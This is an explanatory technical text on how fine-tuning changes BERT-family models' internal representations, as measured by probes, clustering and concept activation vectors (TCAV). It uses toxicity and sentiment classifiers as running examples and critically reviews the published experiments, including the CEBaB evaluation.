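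Fine-tuning BERT-base on SQuAD or bAbI hardly changed how well probes could detect named entities, coreference and relations. It had more effect on question type, such as whether a question asks for a person or a number. From layer 5 onwards, probes detected question type more accurately in the SQuAD model than in the pretrained one. They detected it less accurately in the bAbI model, probably because fixed sentence patterns are enough to find the answers. The same pretrained model can therefore gain or lose information about a concept depending on the training examples. If swear words are enough to predict most of the labels in a toxicity dataset, a classifier trained on it may likewise lose information about whom a comment targets.

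HotpotQA had a different effect on BERT-large. The last layers lost information about entities and coreference that the pretrained model kept to the end.

### How much grammar remains

Merchant and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base for natural language inference (on the MNLI dataset), question answering (on SQuAD), and dependency parsing, which finds the grammatical relations between words. They then ran the eight edge-probing tasks. After training on MNLI or SQuAD, no score fell by more than 2.9 points. For comparison, a BERT with random weights scored 6 to 41 points below the pretrained model. Training on parsing raised the score for phrase types by 4.4 points and lowered that for relations by 2.5.

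From this they concluded that fine-tuning does not cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a network learns a new task. But these scores are all for BERT, and each measures the model as a whole.

Fine-tuning removes more grammatical information from some models than from others. In *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021) fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet (which learns to predict words in varying orders) on six tasks, and used linear probes to test each layer for parts of speech, phrases and semantic tags. On most tasks, BERT kept its grammatical information up to layer 9, whereas the other two began to lose it at layer 5. In the upper layers, probe accuracy fell by more than 35% in RoBERTa and more than 70% in XLNet.

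Despite these losses, the information can remain elsewhere in the network. Durrani and colleagues ranked the individual numbers in the hidden states of all layers by their usefulness to a part-of-speech probe. In RoBERTa, the most useful 5% gave an accuracy of 96.7% before fine-tuning for sentiment and 95.6% afterwards. With the least useful 5%, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 60.4%. The pretrained model had many spare copies of the information, and fine-tuning reduced their number. In BERT, the least useful 5% still gave 94.2% after fine-tuning.

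The task also affected how much grammar the upper layers kept. They kept more after training on paraphrase detection (MRPC), sentence similarity (STS-B) and a small inference dataset (RTE) than after training on sentiment (SST-2), a large inference dataset (MNLI) or deciding whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI). Durrani and colleagues suggest that grammar matters more for the first three tasks. Another possible explanation is that the first three datasets are small and the other three are large, so the models that kept more grammar also had less training to change them. RTE has about 2,500 training examples, while SST-2 has 67,000 and MNLI about 390,000. Fine-tuning on samples of the same size from each task would help to separate the two explanations.

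### Whole sentences and the [CLS] token

A probe that reads only [CLS] can give different results from one that reads all the tokens. *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues, 2020) tested both kinds on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT that uses the same weights in every layer. One probing task was to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had swapped places. The table shows the change in accuracy on this task, in percentage points averaged over the lower or upper layers, after fine-tuning for sentiment or for judging whether a sentence is acceptable English.

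| Model | Fine-tuned for | [CLS], layers 0–6 | [CLS], layers 7–12 | All tokens, layers 0–6 | All tokens, layers 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | sentiment | −1.02 | −4.63 | −0.37 | −3.24 |
| RoBERTa | sentiment | −2.41 | −7.22 | −0.23 | −4.87 |
| ALBERT | sentiment | −1.94 | −5.15 | −0.70 | −2.73 |
| BERT | acceptability | +0.07 | +4.73 | +0.23 | +1.45 |
| RoBERTa | acceptability | +0.58 | +5.35 | +0.69 | +1.74 |
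| ALBERT | acceptability | +1.55 | +3.39 | +0.26 | +0.66 |

Training on acceptability makes word order easier to probe from [CLS], but most of the gain disappears when the probe uses the average of all tokens. The other tokens already contained much of this information, and fine-tuning brought more of it to [CLS]. The attention weights support this explanation, since [CLS] spread its attention over more tokens in RoBERTa's last three layers after fine-tuning.

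The losses from sentiment training remain under both readings, so a change in the information [CLS] collects cannot fully explain them. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning removed the information about word order or only made it unreadable to a linear probe.

### Whether the upper layers change most

The usual summary of these experiments is that fine-tuning changes the upper layers and leaves the lower ones generic. Merchant and colleagues tested this without choosing a concept, using representational similarity analysis. They computed the cosine similarity between every pair of 5,000 tokens at a given layer, once in pretrained BERT and once in the fine-tuned version. The score is the correlation between the two sets of similarities. It is 1 if the tokens have kept the same layout, even if the whole space has rotated.

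The table compares their results with those of the grammar probes.

| Model | Fine-tuned for | Where clear change begins | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | MNLI | last layers | similarity | Merchant and colleagues |
| BERT | SQuAD | after layer 7 | similarity | Merchant and colleagues |
| BERT | dependency parsing | layers 4–5 | similarity | Merchant and colleagues |
| BERT | most of six tasks | after layer 9 | grammar probes | Durrani and colleagues |
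| BERT | MNLI | layers 5–7 | grammar probes | Durrani and colleagues |
| RoBERTa and XLNet | six tasks | layer 5 | grammar probes | Durrani and colleagues |

The summary holds as a rough average, but "upper" can mean the last two layers or more than half the network. The two measures can also give conflicting results. MNLI changed BERT least of the three tasks as measured by similarity, which was still 0.84 at the second-to-last layer, yet it was the task where BERT's losses on the grammar probes began earliest. A modest change in the overall layout may still affect the directions that a grammar probe uses.

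Merchant and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the representations of Wikipedia sentences much less than the representations of text from the fine-tuning task. A researcher who probes a toxicity classifier with newspaper sentences could therefore underestimate how much training changed its representations of the comments it classifies.

Fine-tuning can change a layer even when the task doesn't require it. Merchant and colleagues tested this by freezing the lower layers during fine-tuning. Accuracy on MNLI fell only slightly unless they also froze the last two layers, while SQuAD needed more than three trainable layers. They also removed the upper layers, and a BERT with only three layers was nearly as accurate on MNLI as the full model.

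Durrani and colleagues found something similar when they removed six of RoBERTa's twelve layers. Sentiment accuracy was 92.2% with all the layers, 92.0% without the top six and 83.7% without the bottom six. They interpret the larger drop as a sign that the task needs the grammar in the lower layers. But removing those layers also feeds word embeddings directly into layer 7, which pretraining had adapted to the output of layer 6. This mismatch could lower accuracy even if the task doesn't need grammar.

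### Predicting a classifier's accuracy from probes

If probes measure abilities that a task needs, their scores on a pretrained model should help predict its accuracy after fine-tuning. *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz, 2022) tested this on 25 models. Five were ordinary pretrained models, and the other 20 were copies of four of them, trained further on scrambled text. Seven probing tasks on twelve layers gave 84 scores per model. A linear regression predicted each model's fine-tuned accuracy from some of these scores.

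They compared the typical prediction error with the error of a regression on random numbers:

error reduction = (error with random numbers − error with probes) / error with random numbers

The reduction is how much lower the error is with probe scores than with random numbers, so a drop from 0.10 to 0.02 is a reduction of 80%. With the best three probe scores, the reduction ranged from 42% for RTE to 81% for QNLI. For sentiment it was 73%, and the three scores were for subject number at layer 1, word order at layer 3 and swapped clauses at layer 10.

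These figures are probably too optimistic. There are 95,284 ways to choose three scores out of 84, and the best of so many is likely to fit 25 models well partly by luck. A fairer baseline would be the best of equally many sets of random numbers. The scrambled text may also have damaged both the models' grammar and their sentiment accuracy, so the scores could predict accuracy even if the sentiment classifier doesn't use subject number. Zhu and colleagues present probing as a way to compare models during development with little compute, and a correlation is enough for that purpose.

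### Finding concepts by clustering

A probe can only find a concept that the researcher thought to label. Clustering groups similar hidden states first, and researchers look for names for the groups afterwards. *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) uses clustering to compare BERT, ALBERT and the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning.

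The clustering uses the hidden states that a model produces at one layer for the words in the training texts. Each hidden state starts as its own cluster. The program repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union least increases the spread within clusters, and stops when 600 remain. Because the same word has different hidden states in different sentences, "trump" can belong to one cluster as a verb and to another as a name.

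To label a cluster, they compared it with lists of words for known concepts, such as past-tense verbs. A cluster receives a label if

(words in the cluster that belong to the concept) / (all words in the cluster) ≥ 0.95

A cluster of 40 words counts as "comparative adjectives" if at least 38 of them are comparative adjectives. The same rule links clusters to the classifier's own labels, so a cluster counts as toxic if at least 95% of its word occurrences come from texts that annotators marked as toxic.

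Fine-tuning BERT for sentiment reduced the share of its clusters that matched a part of speech from 17.6% to 11.2%, with the share falling below 5% in the final layers. Fine-tuning it for part-of-speech tagging instead raised the share to about 84% in some layers, compared with at most 23% in any layer of the pretrained model. The upper layers therefore encode less grammar after fine-tuning for sentiment, but more when grammar is the task.

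In the sentiment models, many clusters in the upper layers matched the positive or negative label, while the pretrained models had only neutral clusters. The hate-speech models showed the same pattern, and one cluster at layer 10 of BERT consisted of racial slurs. ALBERT's clusters began to match the label at layer 3, probably because its layers share their weights and it cannot adapt the top ones separately. In the MNLI models, clusters did not match the label. Whether one sentence follows from another depends on both sentences, a relationship that clusters of single words may not capture.

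A cluster that matches a class label does not necessarily represent a concept such as insult. By the last layer, self-attention may have mixed information about the whole comment into every token, so even "the" in a toxic comment could be in a toxic cluster.

Durrani and colleagues therefore tested whether words from these clusters affect the output. They placed one word at a time in front of a sentence and counted how often the predicted label changed. Words from BERT's five strongest toxic clusters at layer 10 turned 65.2% of non-toxic predictions into toxic ones. Words from non-toxic clusters reversed only 11.2% of toxic predictions. In ALBERT, the figures at layer 12 were 91.5% and 0%.

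They conclude that the classifiers rely heavily on trigger words. But a slur in front of a harmless sentence can make it offensive, and a polite word does not cancel an insult, so a good classifier would show some of the same asymmetry. The sentiment results are stronger evidence, because a single added word changed 41% to 45% of BERT's predictions in both directions, although one positive word should rarely outweigh an entire negative sentence.

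### Explaining single predictions through clusters

Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, turned clustering into a method for explaining individual predictions, called LACOAT. It has four steps:

1. It clusters the hidden states of the training texts at each layer, including those of [CLS].
2. It finds the tokens that matter most for a new prediction with integrated gradients. This technique moves from a blank input to the real one in small steps and adds up each token's effect on the output. LACOAT keeps the top tokens that together account for half of the total effect.
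3. A linear classifier assigns the hidden state of each of these tokens to one of the clusters.
4. A language model describes what the new text has in common with examples from the cluster.

The clusters change with depth. At layer 0, RoBERTa's most important token for one negative review fell into a cluster of comparative and superlative adjectives with both positive and negative sentiment. At layer 6, the cluster contained negative adjectives and adverbs. At layer 12, the most important token was [CLS], and its cluster consisted of whole sentences similar to the review.

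The assignment in the third step becomes less reliable near the output. At layer 12 of a BERT sentiment classifier, its first choice was the correct cluster in 68% of cases, and the correct cluster was among its top five in 94%. An explanation may therefore describe a neighbouring cluster instead of the correct one.

To test whether predictions depend on the clusters, Yu and colleagues averaged the hidden states in the most important cluster and subtracted this average from the final [CLS] representation. In a RoBERTa toxicity classifier, this changed 46.4% of the predicted labels and lowered accuracy from 91.6% to 51.8%. Subtracting a random vector of the same size changed only 0.1% of labels. Subtracting the cluster average changed 44.0% of labels for sentiment and 8.8% for MNLI.

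The experiment shows that the subtracted vector matters, but not which concept in it is responsible. Suppose two numbers represent each comment, and the head computes toxicity from the first. Threats lie around (5, 1) and profane comments around (5, −1). Subtracting the average threat from a threat leaves (0, 0), and subtracting the average profane comment leaves (0, 2). The toxicity score drops from 5 to 0 either way, so a changed label isn't evidence that the classifier recognised a threat. A stricter control would subtract the average of another toxic cluster and check whether that changes fewer labels.

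Four annotators judged LACOAT's explanations of 50 predictions, and Yu and colleagues averaged their ratings for each prediction. By these averages, the cluster helped the annotators understand the prediction in 44 cases and made no difference in 6. The language model's description helped in only 17, made no difference in 29 and hindered them in 4. Yu and colleagues withheld the predicted label from the language model because, when given the label, it explained how the text fitted it even when the label was wrong.

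The LACOAT study also included a decoder, the chat version of Llama 2. At its last layer, 67% of the clusters belonged almost entirely to one sentiment, compared with 78% to 95% in the three encoders. The encoders were fine-tuned for sentiment, while Llama 2 was only prompted. The gap could come from the fine-tuning or from the type of model, so it does not show how fine-tuning for moderation would change a decoder's layers.

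## How TCAV tests a text classifier for a concept

Unlike clustering, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) starts with a concept the researcher chooses, such as insult. It measures whether the classifier's score for a class rises when a hidden state moves slightly towards that concept. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for image classifiers and used it to test, for example, whether stripes raise the score for "zebra". The classifier needs no retraining, and the concept doesn't have to be one of its labels.

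### From examples to a concept activation vector

To test a toxicity classifier for the concept of insult, a researcher chooses a layer ℓ and collects a set of insulting comments and a set of random texts. She runs both sets through the classifier, saves each text's hidden state at layer ℓ, and trains a linear classifier (an ordinary linear probe) to separate the hidden states of the two sets.

If the hidden state had only two numbers, r₁ and r₂, the linear classifier might predict "insult" whenever 3r₁ + 4r₂ exceeds a cut-off. The boundary between the groups is then a straight line, and the direction (3, 4) is at right angles to it and points towards the insults. The concept activation vector (CAV), written v, is this direction scaled to length 1. Since (3, 4) has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, v is (0.6, 0.8). With 768 numbers, the boundary is a hyperplane, and the direction at right angles to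 it, which is scaled to give v, is called its normal.

The researcher can also replace the random texts with examples of a second concept, which gives a relative CAV. For example, she could compare profane insults with harmless comments that contain the same swear words, so that profanity contributes little to the direction for insult. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) recommends relative CAVs for finding which of several concepts matters most, rather than whether a concept matters at all.

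A quicker way to compute a CAV is to subtract the average hidden state of the random texts from that of the concept texts. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) cites an average speed-up of about 46 times over logistic regression, a common linear classifier.

The two methods can give different directions. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 higher in insults, and both rise and fall together with the topic. The difference between the averages is then (1, 0). A linear classifier can cancel out the topic by subtracting the second number from the first, so its normal points along (1, −1). If the head's weights are (0.5, 1), a step of (1, 0) raises the toxicity score by 0.5 and a step of (1, −1) lowers it by 0.5. In Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, however, the different methods produced very similar CAVs.

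### Directional derivatives and the TCAV score

The next step is to measure how the class score responds to a small move along the CAV. Let f(x) be the hidden state of text x at layer ℓ, and let h be the rest of the network, which turns that hidden state into the score for one class before the softmax. The directional derivative is

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here ε is the size of the step along v. The gradient ∇h(f(x)) has one entry for each number in the hidden state, which gives the rate at which the class score changes as that number increases. The dot means the same as in the projection formula. If S(x) is 0.6, a step of 0.01 along the CAV raises the score by about 0.006.

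The TCAV score is the share of test texts with a positive directional derivative:

TCAV score = (number of texts in X with S(x) > 0) / (number of texts in X)

X is the set of test texts. Kim and colleagues use inputs from the class under study, so for toxicity X would consist of toxic comments. The table shows the calculation for five texts with the CAV (0.6, 0.8).

| Text | Gradient | S(x) | Positive |
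|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.60 + 0 = 0.60 | yes |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14 | yes |
| 3 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.60 + 0.40 = −0.20 | no |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0 + 0.80 = 0.80 | yes |
| 5 | (0.4, −0.6) | 0.24 − 0.48 = −0.24 | no |

Three of the five derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 3/5, or 0.6.

A step that raises the score for "toxic" can still lower that label's probability after the softmax. This happens when the classifier has a separate score for "not toxic" and the step raises that score more. With two labels, taking the derivative of the difference between the scores avoids this problem.

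TCAV can show whether a classifier uses a concept that a layer encodes. In the earlier example with two insults and their polite versions, the CAV for insult is (1, 1) scaled to length 1, or about (0.71, 0.71). The head that adds the two numbers has a derivative of about 1.4 along the CAV for every comment, so its TCAV score is 1. The head that subtracts the second number from the first has a derivative of 0, so its score is 0.

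But a TCAV score of 0 is ambiguous because zero and negative derivatives both produce it, as Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV*. The score can also change abruptly. If a slightly different set of texts gave the CAV (0.72, 0.69), the head that subtracts would have a derivative of 0.03 for every comment and a TCAV score of 1. With (0.69, 0.72), the derivative would be −0.03 and the score 0. A single CAV therefore can't show whether the classifier uses a concept.

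### Repeated runs and the significance test

Any two sets of texts produce a CAV, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, with a different batch of random examples each time. A concept that matters should give similar scores in all runs. The researchers use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. They halve the significance threshold to correct for multiple testing.

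The value 0.5 follows from symmetry. If the researcher draws two equally large sets from the same pool of random texts, either could serve as the "concept". Swapping them reverses the CAV and the sign of every derivative, which turns a score of 0.8 into 0.2. Both choices are equally likely, so the scores average 0.5.

Yeh and colleagues describe the test as a comparison with random concepts. The researcher computes scores for the real concept, then computes a second set of scores with random texts in place of the concept examples. A common form of the t-test divides the difference between the two means by its estimated error:

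t = (M₁ − M₀) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

M₁, s₁ and n₁ are the mean, standard deviation and number of scores for the real concept, and M₀, s₀ and n₀ are those for random concepts. If the concept insult has a mean score of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.30 over 100 runs, and random concepts have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.40, also over 100 runs, then t = 0.20 / 0.05 = 4. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand tests.

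However, the result depends on the number of runs, which the researcher can choose freely. With 10,000 runs of each kind, a difference of only 0.02 would also give a t of 4. The runs reuse the same pool of concept examples, so a significant result means that the score is stable for these examples. Another researcher's examples of insult might give a different score.

### The size of the effect

The TCAV score depends only on the sign of each derivative, so a concept that raises every toxicity score by a tiny amount gets the same score of 1 as one that raises them all strongly. Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, therefore add a magnitude score:

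magnitude score = (sum of S(x) over the texts with S(x) > 0) / (number of texts in X)

In the example with five texts, the magnitude score is (0.60 + 0.14 + 0.80) / 5 = 0.308. The sum leaves out the two negative derivatives; including them would give 0.22. Because the score cannot be negative, even random concepts usually score above zero, so the magnitude score, like the TCAV score, must be compared with the scores of random concepts.

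The magnitude score also depends on the scale of the hidden states. Suppose a second classifier has hidden states ten times as large and head weights a tenth as large. It makes the same predictions, but its gradients are a tenth as large, and so is its magnitude score if the CAVs have length 1. Using the difference between the average hidden states as the CAV, without rescaling it to length 1, would remove this problem, because that difference would be ten times as large in the second classifier. Nejadgholi and colleagues use the magnitude score to compare classifiers and warn against reading it as an absolute measure.

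Schnoor and colleagues propose a score that reflects both the sign and size of the derivatives. They replace the count of positive derivatives with the average of Φ(α × S(x)), where Φ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. A derivative near zero therefore counts about half as much as a large positive one. The number α controls how steep the function is, and very large values give the ordinary TCAV score. With α = 1, the five texts score 0.58.

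### Concept examples for text

Pictures of striped objects can illustrate the concept "striped" for an image classifier, but texts that share one abstract property and little else are harder to find. In *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022) defined each concept with 100 texts, most of them picked by hand from existing collections of tweets. They tested RoBERTa-based classifiers for concepts that included explicit and implicit abuse.

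Such examples resemble the comments a moderation service receives, but they can have more in common than the intended concept. If most of the implicit examples mention the same country, the CAV will partly represent that country.

Templates allow more control over the wording. In *Towards Procedural Fairness*, Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) filled the sentence "They are ___." with 100 adjectives for each of five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive, based on people's ratings of the words. They chose a minimal sentence to keep out other meanings and unwanted biases. They illustrate the idea by adding such sentences to "I saw these people." The classifier gives that sentence alone a 0.01 probability of being toxic. Adding "They are terrible." raises the probability to 0.56, while adding "They are wonderful." leaves it at 0.01. TCAV tests for the same kind of effect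 by moving the hidden state instead of adding words.

Template sentences are all short and have the same structure, so a linear classifier could separate them from random tweets by length alone. The vector normal to its decision boundary would then partly represent the template. A contrast set of neutral adjectives in the same template would remove most of this difference. Wenkmann and Garreau used only single words, hand-picking positive, negative and neutral adjectives to test a BERT classifier of film reviews.

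### Averaged and contrastive CAVs

A contrastive CAV compares concept texts with other texts, as the original method does. Nejadgholi and colleagues tried this in their 2022 work on implicit abuse, but the choice of random texts affected the results so strongly that they could not reproduce them. They switched to a simpler formula, which uses no contrast texts:

v = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

Each r is the final [CLS] representation of one concept example. A CAV is the average of the representations of five examples drawn at random from the concept's 100, and this sampling was repeated 1,000 times. The table compares this design with two later ones by the same researchers.

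| Study | Concept examples | Texts per CAV | Test texts | Mean score of random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nejadgholi and colleagues, abuse (2022) | mostly hand-picked tweets | 5, averaged | 2,000 tweets | 0.00 |
| Nejadgholi and colleagues, sentiment (2022) | template sentences | 50, averaged | 1,000 tweets | 0 |
| Nejadgholi and colleagues, emotions (2023) | template sentences | 50, against 200 random texts | 2,000 tweets | 0.5 to 0.7 |

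With averaged CAVs, random concepts scored 0 for every classifier and label. When contrastive CAVs were used again in 2023, random concepts scored 0.5 for one classifier and 0.7 for the other two, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Nejadgholi and colleagues treat the zeros as the expected result for texts without a common theme. Under the original test, however, a random concept should average 0.5, and a consistent score of 0 would count as strong evidence that the concept lowers the class score.

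The missing contrast explains the difference. Let m be the average [CLS] representation of ordinary texts, and let d be the difference between the concept examples and that average. An averaged CAV is m + d, so its directional derivative has two parts:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · m + ∇h(f(x)) · d

Only the second part depends on the concept. For random texts, d is close to zero, so nearly all that remains is the first part, which is the same for every concept.

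The sign of the first part is easiest to see with a linear head, which computes the toxicity score as w · r + b, where w is the list of weights, r is the [CLS] representation and b is a constant. The gradient is w for every text. Since w · m is the average score of ordinary texts minus b, and most ordinary texts are not toxic, w · m will be negative unless b is strongly negative. When w · m is negative, random concepts score 0.

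The following example uses two-dimensional hidden states, with w = (1, 1) and b = 0. The CAVs are not normalized to unit length, but this doesn't affect the TCAV score.

| Texts | Average hidden state | Derivative, averaged CAV | TCAV score | Derivative, contrastive CAV | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | (−4, 1) | −3 | 0 | near 0 | 0 or 1 by chance |
| Profane insults | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
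| Veiled insults | (−3, 2) | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Veiled insults raise the toxicity score by 2 compared with random texts, and the contrastive CAV detects this. The averaged CAV gives them a TCAV score of 0 because the increase of 2 does not outweigh the −3 from ordinary texts. Nejadgholi and colleagues list three possible reasons for a score of 0: the concept did not occur in the training data, it is irrelevant to the label, or its examples have too little in common. This example shows a fourth, that the classifier responds to the concept but too weakly to outweigh the average text.

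For a linear head, the derivative along an averaged CAV is the average toxicity score of the concept examples minus b. The test then only shows whether the classifier gives these examples a high score, which the researcher could find out by running the classifier on them.

A linear head has the same gradient for every test text, so all the derivatives for a given CAV are equal, and each CAV, averaged or contrastive, scores exactly 0 or 1. A mean of 0.75 over 1,000 CAVs would mean that 750 of them pointed in a direction that raises the toxicity score, not that the concept affects three quarters of the comments.

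The published standard deviations let us check this. If every score is 0 or 1 and the mean is M, the standard deviation is √(M × (1 − M)). In the 2022 experiments on abuse, one concept had a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.41, close to the 0.43 that the formula gives. Nejadgholi and colleagues also noticed that the choice of test texts hardly affected the scores, as we would expect if the head were nearly linear. In the sentiment experiments, one concept had a mean of 0.87 and a standard deviation of 0.04, far below the 0.34 that the formula gives. Most of those CAVs must have scored close to 0.87, so there was evidently a nonlinear step between the [CLS] representation and the score.

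The same reasoning may explain why the contrastive results were hard to reproduce. If the head is nearly linear and the concept has little effect, replacing a few of the random texts can flip a CAV's score from 0 to 1. An averaged CAV is more stable partly because m, which is unrelated to the concept, is the same in every run.

A researcher can keep the speed of averaging and still remove m. Schnoor and colleagues give two formulas for this:

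v = μ(concept) − μ(random)

v = μ(concept) − μ(all)

Here μ is the average hidden state of the concept texts, the random texts, or both sets together. The two CAVs point in the same direction, because including the concept texts in the second average only shortens the difference between the averages, by half if the sets are equally large. Both formulas therefore give the same TCAV score, and random concepts again score 0.5 on average.

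### What the choice of layer tests

At the last layer, TCAV tests only the classification head, because only the head lies between the [CLS] representation and the class score. If the head is linear, the TCAV score shows only whether the CAV v and the head's weights w point in broadly the same direction. The derivative w · v is more informative because it also shows how strongly the class score responds.

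At layer 6 of a 12-layer model, h consists of layers 7 to 12 and the head. The gradient passes back through all of them and differs from text to text because self-attention and the other nonlinear steps depend on the input. Moving the activation at "clown" a small step towards the insult concept might raise the toxicity score of "You are a clown." but have no effect on "He trained as a clown." The TCAV score can therefore lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and it measures the share of test texts whose toxicity score rises with such a step.

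A test at the last layer can miss a concept that the classifier uses earlier, as BERT may do with phrase boundaries. For example, a toxicity classifier might encode whom a comment addresses in its middle layers and turn this into a general sign of toxicity in later ones. The CAV for the addressee may then have a clear effect at layer 6 and none at layer 12. The researcher has to compute a new CAV for each layer, because a direction in one layer's space may not have the same meaning in another's.

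Kim and colleagues interpret TCAV scores in layers near the output as showing a more direct influence on the prediction. In the image classifiers they tested, the striped texture affected the score for "zebra" in earlier layers, while a concept for people's race had a stronger effect on "ping-pong ball" closer to the output. The linear classifiers behind the CAVs had high accuracy for colours throughout the network, while their accuracy for objects and other abstract concepts increased in the higher layers. The layer where this accuracy peaks need not be the layer with the highest TCAV score.

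Below the last layer, the researcher also has to decide which tokens' hidden states to move. With a linear head on [CLS], the other tokens' hidden states can't affect the result at layer 12, but at layer 6 they still can, through self-attention. Moving only [CLS] at layer 6 therefore tests only part of the information that the later layers receive. At layer 0, moving only [CLS] tests nothing, because its vector is the same in every text and so can't separate the concept examples from the random ones.

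Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, include all the tokens. They train the linear classifier on every token's hidden state and compute a directional derivative for each token:

Sᵢ(x) = aᵢ × (gᵢ · v)

In this formula, gᵢ is the gradient for token i, and aᵢ is the attention weight from [CLS] to that token at the chosen layer, averaged over the attention heads. The average of Sᵢ(x) over all tokens replaces S(x) in the TCAV score.

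Eggen and colleagues tested this version on an image transformer, whose tokens are patches of a picture. In the early layers, some patches were much more sensitive to the concept than others, but these differences shrank in later layers. Eggen and colleagues suggest that self-attention spreads information about the concept across the tokens. If text classifiers behave the same way, [CLS] alone would be a poor guide to a concept's influence in the early layers and a better one in later layers.

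## How far TCAV scores can be trusted

The significance test for TCAV checks whether a score is stable, but a stable score can still be wrong. To check whether the score is right, researchers need a classifier whose response to the concept has been measured in another way.

### Restaurant reviews with known effects

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built the *CEBaB* dataset for this purpose, starting with 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking website OpenTable. Crowdworkers rewrote the reviews to make one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive, negative or unmentioned while keeping everything else the same, which brought the total to 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled the aspects of each text, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars. In a simplified example from the paper, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" gets four stars, and the version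 with terrible lobster gets two.

The researchers then fine-tuned BERT-base to predict the number of stars. They trained it on only one version of each review, so it could not learn the effect of an edit by comparing versions. The true effect of an edit is the classifier's output for the edited review minus its output for the original.

On average, changing the food from negative to positive raised the classifier's rating by 1.90 stars and the workers' rating by 1.84. The same change for service raised the classifier's rating by 1.42 stars and the workers' by 0.98. An explanation of the classifier should predict the 1.42-star rise, even though the workers' rating rose less.

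### Measuring the error of an explanation

The classifier's output is a list of probabilities, one per label, so the effect of an edit is also a list of numbers. An explanation method predicts this list without seeing the edited text, and its error is the average distance between prediction and truth:

error = (1 / number of edits) × Σ distance(true effect, predicted effect)

Abraham and colleagues used three distances to compare the two lists as vectors. The cosine distance depends only on their directions. It is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. The size difference depends only on their lengths, and the Euclidean distance depends on both.

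Suppose a classifier with the labels negative, neutral and positive gives an original review the probabilities (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and the edited version (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The true effect is (0.5, −0.1, −0.4), with a length of 0.65. If a method predicts half of each change, its cosine distance is 0 and its size difference is 0.32. Predicting the exact opposite of each change gives a cosine distance of 2 and a size difference of 0.

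No method can reach zero error, because workers can edit a review in many ways to meet the same goal. When two workers edited the same review with the same goal, the ratings of their versions usually differed by at most one star.

### TCAV and the matching baseline

The simplest method in the comparison, a matching baseline, predicts how the classifier's output would change if a review praised the food instead of criticising it. It finds another real review that praises the food and has the same labels for the other aspects, then takes the difference between the classifier's outputs for the two reviews. S-Learner fits a small regression that predicts the classifier's output from the four aspect labels, then changes one label. The conditional average ignores the other aspects and takes the difference between the average outputs for reviews with one food label and reviews with another. ConceptSHAP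 divides the output among the concepts by testing them in different combinations. INLP and CausaLM predict the effect of removing a concept from the model's representation.

The table shows the errors for the five-star BERT classifier. Lower is better.

| Method | Direction (cosine) | Size | Both (Euclidean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Matching baseline | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
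| Conditional average | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| S-Learner | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |

Most methods did not beat the matching baseline. S-Learner beat it on Euclidean distance, and INLP was about level with it on direction, but no method did as well as the baseline on size. INLP's result depended on the model. On GPT-2, its direction error was 1.00, no better than guessing.

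TCAV's direction error was between 0.99 and 1.02 for all four models tested, with two, three or five labels. On BERT, its size and Euclidean errors were almost equal, as we would expect from a method that predicts almost no change for any edit. Such predictions would also explain why TCAV's size error was lower with only two labels (0.30, compared with 0.52 for random guesses), if most edits barely changed that classifier's output.

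### Whether this was a fair test of TCAV

One defense of TCAV is that Kim and colleagues designed it to show the direction of a concept's influence over a whole class, not to predict the effect of changing one review. Abraham and colleagues changed the method by using each review's directional derivative, mapped to the range from −1 to 1, instead of the share of positive derivatives. They state that they did not evaluate predictions of average effects.

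The experiment does not test the usual TCAV score, as the reply points out. But TCAV also did no better than guessing when measured by cosine distance, which ignores the size of an effect. The usual score counts the signs of the same derivatives, so it is uninformative about a class if those signs are unrelated to the concept's effect.

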